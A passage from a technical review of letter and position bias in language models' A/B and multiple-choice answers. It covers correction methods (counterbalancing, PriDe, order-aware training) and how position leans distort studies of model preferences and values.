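PriDe left the flip rate unchanged overall, but on average 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started, as we would expect from the table of five pairs if leans vary. The correction did reflect a real letter preference, though. When Ok and colleagues divided by the same prior with its letters scrambled, the skew rose instead of falling.

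Without correction, changing the order of the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs. PriDe did not change that figure, but combining orders reduced it to 10.6%.

Combining orders removed only some of the flips here because a reversal swaps A with D and B with C. This cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. With two options, the reversal is the only other order, so the combined answer is the same whichever order comes first. The flip rate after counterbalancing an A/B test is therefore zero by construction, and is no evidence that the correction worked. Ok and colleagues left two-option tests out of this comparison for this reason.

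The evidence has to come from accuracy. In an A/B test, each flipping pair was right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counted as half right. Counterbalancing makes it fully right or fully wrong. If a share $r$ of the flipping pairs settle on the right answer,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = F\left(r - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the first model, with 60 pairs right in both orders and 30 that flip, settles 20 of the 30 correctly once its letter preference is removed. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. With 15 settled correctly, accuracy stays at 75%, and with 10 it falls to 70%. For Mixtral on BLiMP, the estimated gain of 7.5 points from removing the preference would require about 69% of the flipping pairs to settle on the good sentence. That seems possible, but the evidence is weak on flipping pairs, so $r$ should be well below the model's accuracy on the others.

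In the tests by Ok and colleagues, the model settled on a wrong option for about 39% of the questions where its answer stopped flipping. In nine out of ten of these cases, it had already chosen that option most often across the orders. It had answered some of the questions wrong in every rotation, switching only between wrong options, which requires at least three options.

Recent results on other kinds of models fit the pattern of large gains in stability and small gains in accuracy. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) tested questions about pictures and averaged log probabilities over rotations of the option list. Across four models and two benchmarks, the share of answers that changed with the order fell from 4.9–12.7% to 1.2–2.4%, while accuracy rose by 0.2–1.1 points. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, averaged over ten orders in a small encoder,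 which scores all the options in one pass without generating text. The accuracy gain on held-out questions was at most 2.2 points and never clearly different from zero.

### What a second order costs

Counterbalancing doubles the number of A/B prompts but does not have to double the computation. Guda and colleagues store the model's internal results for the instruction and question, which are the same in every order, and process only the options again. This saved up to 54.4% of the tokens in their tests. If an instruction takes 40 tokens and two labelled sentences together take 20, two separate prompts need 120 tokens, and sharing the instruction cuts that to 80. The instruction must come before the sentences, because the model's internal results for a token depend on everything earlier in the prompt.

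With a fixed amount of computing power, one could also use a less precise copy of the model and use the computation saved to ask each question again with the options in a second order. *Bits or permutations?* tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, on 1,200 four-option questions per model. It simulated storing the weights with fewer bits and measured how much weight data the model reads, counting one prompt at the standard 16 bits as 1.

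| Weights and orders | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, two orders | 0.53 | 40.4% | 64.8% |
| 3 bits, four orders | 0.81 | 26.0% | 28.0% |

Asking each question with the options in two orders at 6 bits used fewer computing resources and was more accurate than asking in one order at full precision. At 4 bits, the damage to the model outweighed the benefit of a second order. Compressing a model this far can also create a letter preference. The smaller model answered "A" 78% of the time at 4 bits, although it had chosen D most often at full precision.

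These figures come from very small models and the simplest way of rounding weights, so the thresholds may differ for other models and rounding methods. Averaging over two orders cancels the lean in an A/B prompt but only part of it in a four-option list. Averaging over four orders also improved calibration in this study. At full precision, it reduced the average gap between the smaller model's stated probability and its actual accuracy from 18 to 3 percentage points.

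### Training a model to ignore the order

Training against the preference takes work up front, but each question then needs only one prompt. Adding reordered examples alone may not be enough. *Zuse* (2026), a model for making choices in European languages, flipped its answer on 13.6% of questions before reordered copies of the training data were added and 13.1% after. Penalising changed answers worked better, cutting flips in a 4-billion-parameter version from 10.5% to 6.8%, but it lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. A milder penalty on a 27-billion-parameter version caused no visible loss of accuracy.

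Guda and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for changing an option's probability when the options are reordered, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model can avoid this penalty entirely by giving every option the same probability in every order, so they added a second term that rewards confident answers. The training changed only a small set of added weights and reduced their measure of bias by 58% on average.

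Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, a different team from the one behind PriDe, use reinforcement learning. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts, so an answer can count as good because it beats other answers in an order that suits the model. The new version, PA-GRPO, makes two changes:

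- It compares each answer with the average over both orders.
- It adds a reward when answers in the two orders choose the same option and a penalty when they don't.

MT-Bench, where a model decides which of two chatbot replies is better, is the test that most resembles A/B prompting. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the model made the same choice with the replies in either order.

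| Model | Untrained | PriDe | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.2 | 46.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which rewards right answers in each order separately. The extra terms added 7.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for the largest Qwen model. Llama's first and last figures also come from different prompts, since the untrained model answered directly and the trained one reasoned first. When both answered directly, training raised consistency from 25.2% to 85.5%, and when both reasoned, from 68.2% to 88.0%. Accuracy also rose, from 59.6% for the untrained model answering directly to 77.6% for the trained model with reasoning, so the model did not simply become consistently wrong.

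But the preferences hadn't disappeared. On JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder, the three trained models still changed their choice on 25–42% of pairs. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also swapped the letters and the places separately. On another set of pairs, PreferenceBench, trained Llama was 87.2% consistent under the usual swap, which changes both together, but only 62.8% consistent when just the letters changed and 66.9% when just the places changed.

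Training may have taught the model to balance a preference for a letter against an opposite preference for a position, which wouldn't show up in the two ordinary orders. The unusual layouts may also have confused the model, since its accuracy was about 12 points lower with them. Either way, the repair worked mainly in the format used in training.

Training is also unsuitable for some purposes. It can produce a more reliable judge of chatbot replies, but a researcher who wants to know what grammar a model learned can't retrain it without changing what they're studying. They can use counterbalancing or PriDe instead, since neither changes the model.

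### What no correction can restore

All these methods remove a preference from the model's answers, but sometimes the answers contain little other information. The 3-bit Qwen3 models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, however many orders the researchers averaged. The same would happen to a large model that understood both sentences but lost track of which letter belonged to which. If the log-odds of "A" and "B" don't reflect the model's judgment, adding them up won't recover it, but scoring the sentences one at a time might.

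A correction can't make the model prefer the right sentence either. In the fifth pair in the PriDe table, the model favours the bad sentence, and both corrections lower its score from one out of two to zero. The lower score is still a better measurement because it reflects the model's judgment.

Old results also often can't be corrected. If a study kept only one letter per pair, from one order, nobody can tell which answers depended on the order. The signal detection estimates for the models of Ide and colleagues use assumptions to adjust an average, but they don't identify any pair that the model would have answered differently.

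Finally, balancing the order does not remove clues in the options themselves. In the test where Ovcharov hid the exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still picked the right answer 35.7% of the time on average over the four places, compared with 25% for guessing. Its preference for the last place had cancelled out, so the remaining advantage must have come from the wording of the options. Similarly, if one sentence in a minimal pair describes a more likely event than the other, as in some of the faulty Chinese pairs, it keeps that advantage under either letter.

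## Using A/B questions to find out what models prefer

A strong bias towards one letter lowers a model's score on a grammar test, so researchers have a reason to look for it. But there is no correct answer to whether a model would rather receive $3,000 or a car. On questions like this, the bias can look like a preference or hide one, and it can't be detected from the score.

### How a lean creates a preference, and how it hides one

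Suppose a model chooses between two outcomes, X and Y. The table uses the same addition as for minimal pairs, with the model's preference for X in place of the evidence. Both quantities are in log-odds, so a negative preference means the model prefers Y.

| Preference for X | Lean towards A | Chooses X when X is under A | Chooses X when X is under B | Average of both orders | Without the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
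| 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 57% | 21% | 39% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% | 73% |

In the first row, the model has no preference, but it would choose X 69% of the time if X were always under A. In the second row, the model prefers Y, but the same fixed order would make it appear to prefer X. Averaging over both orders corrects these two cases but not the third, where the model answers A almost every time. The average there is 51%, which looks like no preference, although the model would choose X 73% of the time without its lean toward A.

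Adding the log-odds from the two orders would recover the preference, but many preference studies have only the letters.

A fixed order is also a problem in practice. *GYROval* tested 20 models on 225 questions about cultural values and always listed the two answers in the same order. A model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side, such as the secular side of a choice between sacred and secular values. A word-based check could identify the counted answer in 141 of the questions, and that answer came second in 129 of them. On these 141 questions, a model with no values that picked the second option 69% of the time would score 66%, and one that picked the first option 69% of the time would score 34%.

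The benchmark's main finding is that models keep roughly the same ranking when the topic, role, language or temperature changes. A steady preference for one letter could also produce that stability. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include the number of questions or the size of the effects. *GYROval* recommends checks that need no answer key, such as the flip rate and whether each position gets half of the choices over both orders.

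### A preference model with a position term

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) estimated the lean and the preferences together. (This is a different team from the one behind *My Answer is C*.) It tested 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to carry out the option it chose. In one experiment, the model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two work tasks from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and started on it. In a third, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

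For the questions and work tasks, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one option beats the other. They added a constant for position:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first option } i)}{P(\text{second option } j)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \alpha$$

Here $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the scores of the two options, and $\alpha$ is the lean towards the first. Suppose a model picks question X over question Y 80% of the time when X comes first, but only 40% of the time when X comes second. The log-odds of picking the first option are then 1.39 when X comes first and 0.41 when Y does. The lean $\alpha$ is half the sum of these, 0.90, and the preference for X, $\beta_X - \beta_Y$, is half their difference, 0.49. Without the lean, the model would choose X 62% of the time.

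With enough pairs, the fit doesn't require each one to be shown in both orders. Each question appeared with nine others, sometimes as the first option and sometimes as the second, so a model that favours the first option produces a different pattern of answers from one that prefers a particular question.

Wang and colleagues report the results in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. Positive numbers mean a lean towards the first option.

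| Model | Thinks before answering | Lean on questions | Lean on work tasks | Odds between equally liked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | +483 | +964 | 257 to 1 for the first |
| Mistral Large | No | −244 | +716 | 62 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | −263 | −639 | 40 to 1 for the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | −284 | +196 | 3.1 to 1 for the first |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | +95 | +346 | 7.3 to 1 for the first |
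| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | −162 | +34 | 1.2 to 1 for the first |
| GPT 5.4 | When needed | −62 | −78 | 1.6 to 1 for the second |

Ignoring direction, the nine models that didn't think leaned by an average of 230 points on questions and 417 on work tasks, compared with 94 and 101 for the eleven that did. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking may let a model consider both options more fully. But the thinking models were also stronger, averaging 42 on a general index of ability against 26 for the others, and reasoning has had mixed effects on sensitivity to order elsewhere. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are a closer comparison because they share a base model. R1, which thinks, leaned less than V3 on questions (165 points against 374) but not on tasks (55 against 5).

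Several models favoured the second option when choosing between questions but the first when choosing between tasks. Using a single constant for each set of material assumes that the lean is the same for every pair in that set, which these reversals make doubtful. The task descriptions vary in length, for example, and Wang and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions strengthen the lean.

When a model almost always picks the first option, its answers also give little information about its preferences. If Llama 3.3 70B preferred one task to another by 400 points, or odds of 10 to 1, it would still choose the less-preferred task 96% of the time when that task came first. Its scores therefore depend heavily on the few times it chose the second option.

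The evidence for the preferences that models share is stronger. Nearly every model preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers based on what models write when they can write freely, and all 20 disliked giving recommendations and making ethical judgments. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. Position bias is unlikely to explain this agreement, because the order was random and the models differed in which position they favored.

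Two other analyses have no position term. In the experiment with shorter and longer tasks, Wang and colleagues modelled the chance of choosing the shorter task from its length alone. Because the order was random, a lean towards one position wouldn't favour the shorter task, but it would pull the results towards 50%. If weaker models leaned more, as they often did in the other experiments, this could explain part of the finding that stronger models are more averse to tedious work.

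Their measure of inconsistency is also affected by the order of the options. It counts cycles, in which a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A model that always takes the first option would produce a cycle in a quarter of randomly ordered triplets, the same rate as choosing at random. Stronger models may therefore produce fewer cycles partly because they lean less toward one position. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a lean of 200 points or more, the correlation between ability and cycles on questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. On work tasks, the remaining correlation was −0.25, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models.

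They still prefer the figures for all 20 models because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures describe the choices fairly, but they are less useful for finding out whether stronger models have more consistent likes and dislikes, because a model with a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce cycles if it leans toward one letter.

Economists use the same kind of constant in choice models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for particular features. Llama 3.3 70B leaned moderately towards the first option, GPT-4o hardly leaned at all, and Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. A constant can't correct for a model that always chooses the first option, because its choices contain no information about the features.

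### Whether following the letter means indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent systems of values that become more coherent as models grow. They took pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", from a list of 500 and asked 23 models to choose A or B. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility model that is closely related to Bradley–Terry and lets each outcome's value vary around an average.

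Some models gave the same letter whichever option came first. On pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o usually answered A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. Under that interpretation, pooling the two orders gives the right result, because a model that always answers A picks each option half the time.

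Their main example offers GPT-4o money or a car:

| Amount of money | Money under A | Car under A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | The car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | Depends on the order |
| $10,000 | A | B | The money both times |

In this example, a large enough difference in value overrides GPT-4o's letter preference, but the results don't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. The simple model with a constant lean produces the same table if the preference for the money is −2 at $1,000, 0.3 at $3,000 and 2 at $10,000, with a lean of 0.8 towards A. In that case, GPT-4o slightly prefers the money at $3,000, but the lean towards A outweighs this preference.

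Their other evidence is that utility models fit better when they use both orders. This would happen whether the letter is a signal of indifference or a habit that overrules a weak preference, because pooling the orders removes a distortion from the data in either case.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments give the indifference reading some support, since models leaned far more strongly toward one letter when the two portfolios were identical. But a strong lean can also hide a real preference. In the third row of the opening table, a model asked ten times in each order would have an 81% chance of answering A all 20 times. Pooling those answers would show an even split, even though the real preference is 73 to 27.

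How much harm this does depends on the model. GPT-4o's lean was small enough for $1,000 and $10,000 to overcome it, so it seems reasonable to treat the range between them as rough indifference. Mazeika and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B. If its lean on their outcomes were anything like its 964 points on work tasks, it would outweigh even a 100-to-1 preference between outcomes, and it would be wrong to call that indifference.

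Token probabilities could help settle the question. A researcher could raise the money from $2,500 to $4,000 in small steps and measure the log-odds of A in both orders. If the preference implied by the two orders rose steadily with the amount, the model would still be distinguishing between offers even though it answered A every time. If the implied preference stayed at zero over a range of amounts, the model would be better described as indifferent over that range.

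Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on the labels by replacing A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pooled rankings don't depend much on the labels, but it doesn't explain why the models follow a letter on close pairs.

### Giving the model a way not to choose

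The most direct reply to Mazeika and colleagues, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), examined their finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. It compared lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale required a preference for one country, while the five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle. Both used every pair of countries in both orders, with three repeats.

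When the questions included a middle option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. Without that option, its answers again produced a ranking of countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the questions.

This shows that the ranking depends on the forced format, but not that it is noise. If GPT-4o were only favoring a letter or position, asking in both orders should have evened out the countries. GPT-4o may have a weak tendency that it expresses only when it has to choose, or it may have learned to say that all lives are equal whatever its other tendencies. The study also averaged ratings, while the original converted choices into exchange rates between lives, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable.

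A forced choice can make a tiny preference look important. If a model favours one country over another by 0.1 in log-odds, it chooses the favoured country only 52.5% of the time. With enough repeats, that country would still rank higher, and the ranking alone wouldn't show how small the difference was.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026; not the 2025 paper on tokens with the same short title) tested neutral answers on 24 models. The models first compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 moral dilemmas that set the values against each other. The paper checked whether the ranking of values from the abstract comparisons matched the ranking from the dilemmas.

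| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher |
| "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 in the first setting to 0.7 in the second. Models answered 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons neutrally, and the researchers dropped those answers before ranking the values. The model presumably had a clear preference in the remaining comparisons, and these predicted its choices in the dilemmas better.

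The correlation dropped in the third setting because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. A low correlation there doesn't mean that a model acts against its stated values.

A model can favour or avoid a neutral option for reasons unrelated to its preference between the other two. If it answers "Depends" every time, it may be avoiding commitment, just as a model that answers A every time may be favouring the letter. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a model compared two responses and could answer C if they were similar. It strongly favoured A or B over C, and often kept the same letter when the responses were swapped. The researchers asked in both orders and used the lower of the two probabilities for each verdict, so a verdict scored high only if the model gave it a high probability both times.

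A model that picks the same letter when the options are swapped may be indifferent between them. A researcher could test this by offering the same pairs with and without a neutral answer. If the explanation is right, the pairs on which the model follows the letter should be the ones it marks as equal when a neutral answer is available.

### Cycles that remain when both orders are pooled

Even when a model has no letter preference, one ranking may not describe its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested seven open models on jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. The models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings, under randomly assigned labels.

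If one ranking with random noise explains a model's choices, then a model that usually prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z at least as strongly as it prefers X to Y or Y to Z. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than noise would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

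To rule out order effects, they repeated the test within each wording and order, and the violations remained. Holding the order fixed doesn't remove a lean, however, and can even create cycles. Suppose a model's scores for X, Y and Z are 0, 0.8 and 1.6, it leans towards the first option by 1, and the list always follows the order X, Y, Z:

- X against Y: 0 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so the model chooses X.
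- Y against Z: 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2, so it chooses Y.
- X against Z: 0 − 1.6 + 1 = −0.6, so it chooses Z.

The model has one consistent ranking and one constant lean, but its choices form a cycle.

The test on the pooled choices is stronger evidence. If $d$ is the difference between two items' scores, $\ell$ is the lean and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, the chance of choosing the item with the higher score, averaged over both orders, is

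$$\frac{\sigma(d+\ell) + \sigma(d-\ell)}{2}$$

This always rises with $d$ and is above one half whenever $d$ is positive. A constant lean therefore weakens preferences in the pooled choices but can't cause the violations. A lean that varies between pairs could cause them by weakening one comparison more than the others. But as long as the lean is the same in both orders of a pair, it can't turn the pooled majority against the higher-scored item, so it can't explain a full cycle like the one with the athlete.

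Chawla and colleagues propose that a model combines several consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. On the accident dilemmas, they estimated one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But they also estimated nearly five for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where there is a right answer and values shouldn't matter. Some of these extra rankings may just describe patterns in a model's mistakes.

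Their statistical model includes a chance that the answer is a fair coin toss, but no term for position. When a language model chooses by letter, its pooled answers look like coin tosses. If it does this on only some pairs, a single rate of coin tosses for each ranking can't fit the pattern, and the statistical model might need an extra ranking to fit it. Adding a position term for each type of pair would show whether fewer rankings are needed.

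### Survey answers and pairs of texts

The same ambiguity appears when researchers give language models questionnaires written for people. According to the summary in *GYROval*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the letter A across 43 models, even with the options in random order. After they adjusted for order and labels, the answers were close to uniformly random.

The models may have had no opinions, or they could have had weak ones that disappeared in the adjustment, because averaging over orders turns even a strong letter preference into an even spread, as in the opening table. Either way, the original answers provide little evidence about any population the models are supposed to represent.

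Pairs of texts provide clearer evidence, because a recent reanalysis separates choices that depended on position from choices that didn't. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that models prefer descriptions written by models to those written by people, which they called AI–AI bias. Five models chose between the two kinds of text for products, research papers and films, with every pair shown in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the stored counts in October.

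In the 27 runs that recorded position, models chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. In the median run, the model picked the same position in both orders on 40% of items. The rate also varied within a single model, which chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day. These are older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but @LechMazur's story comparisons showed that position effects haven't gone away.

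Asking in both orders didn't fully protect the original comparison. An item that position decides gives one win to each text, which pulls the result towards 50%. If $s$ is the share of such items and $c$ is the share of the remaining items that the model-written text wins,

$$\text{observed share} = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)c$$

Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. Position bias can explain this gap without the model disliking its own writing, since position decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. Solving the equation with $s = 0.72$ gives $c \approx 96\%$, the rate at which it chose its own descriptions among items it decided the same way in both orders. That rate is 1.9 points higher than the one for other models' descriptions.

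Mixtral 8x22B had the opposite problem. It seemed to favour its own descriptions by 12.1 points, but the difference fell to 0.2 points after excluding the items where position decided its answer. So counterbalancing can still leave a false difference between two sets of questions if the lean affects one set more than the other.

Dropping those items leaves only the ones on which the model had the clearest preference, so 96% is too high as an estimate of Llama's preference over all items. Reporting $s$ and $c$ together avoids choosing between a figure that is too close to 50% and one that is too far from it.

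The main finding of Laurito and colleagues still holds. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favour their own text beyond this shared preference. The estimated advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

### Other ways to ask

Sentence scoring works well for grammar but is little help with preferences, because the probability a model assigns to "You receive a car" depends on how often people write about receiving cars.

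Commercial models rarely come with token probabilities. Researchers can sample answers repeatedly instead, but this is practical only if the model's lean toward one letter is moderate. With the lean of 5 in the opening table, the model answers A 99.8% of the time in one order and 98.2% in the other. A researcher would need roughly 650 answers per order to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

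Changing the amount of money on offer can take less work. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000. Trying amounts in between would show where it starts to follow the letter and where it stops. If its preference for one letter is constant, the amount at which it values the two options equally lies between those limits, and a wide gap between them means that the letter preference is large compared with the value of the money. This method needs only the letters the model answers with, but it works only when one of the options has an amount to change.

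A researcher could also have the model rate each option separately and compare the ratings, which cancels a constant tendency to agree, as in Yes/No scoring. That tendency can be so strong that a single rating is hard to interpret. *GYROval* cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which models that agreed with a set of statements also tended to agree with opposite statements. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 for people.

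Separate ratings can also hide small differences, since two options can tie at 3 out of 5. When GPT-4o and other models assessed cover letters in *Randomness, Not Representation*, their separate ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, while direct comparisons produced a wider spread and more extreme results.

Asking for an amount of money instead of a letter avoids ties, but doesn't guarantee a consistent set of preferences. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates of what a person would pay follow rules like this one. They concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise the answers.

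Preferences measured with A/B questions can also be checked against a model's behaviour outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the pairwise choices of seven models predicted other choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy on average. But Wang and colleagues report no reliable effect from using those preferences to encourage better work. Accurate prediction of A/B answers is evidence that the answers follow a stable pattern, but not yet that the model has a motive that affects anything else.

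Wang and colleagues also let their 20 models write about anything they wanted. A labelling model described 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. This fits the A/B experiment, in which the models strongly preferred "leisure" questions, which mostly invited abstract reflection. Free writing can support a preference found with A/B questions, but it can't rank topics a model never chooses to write about, such as tasks in retail or real estate.
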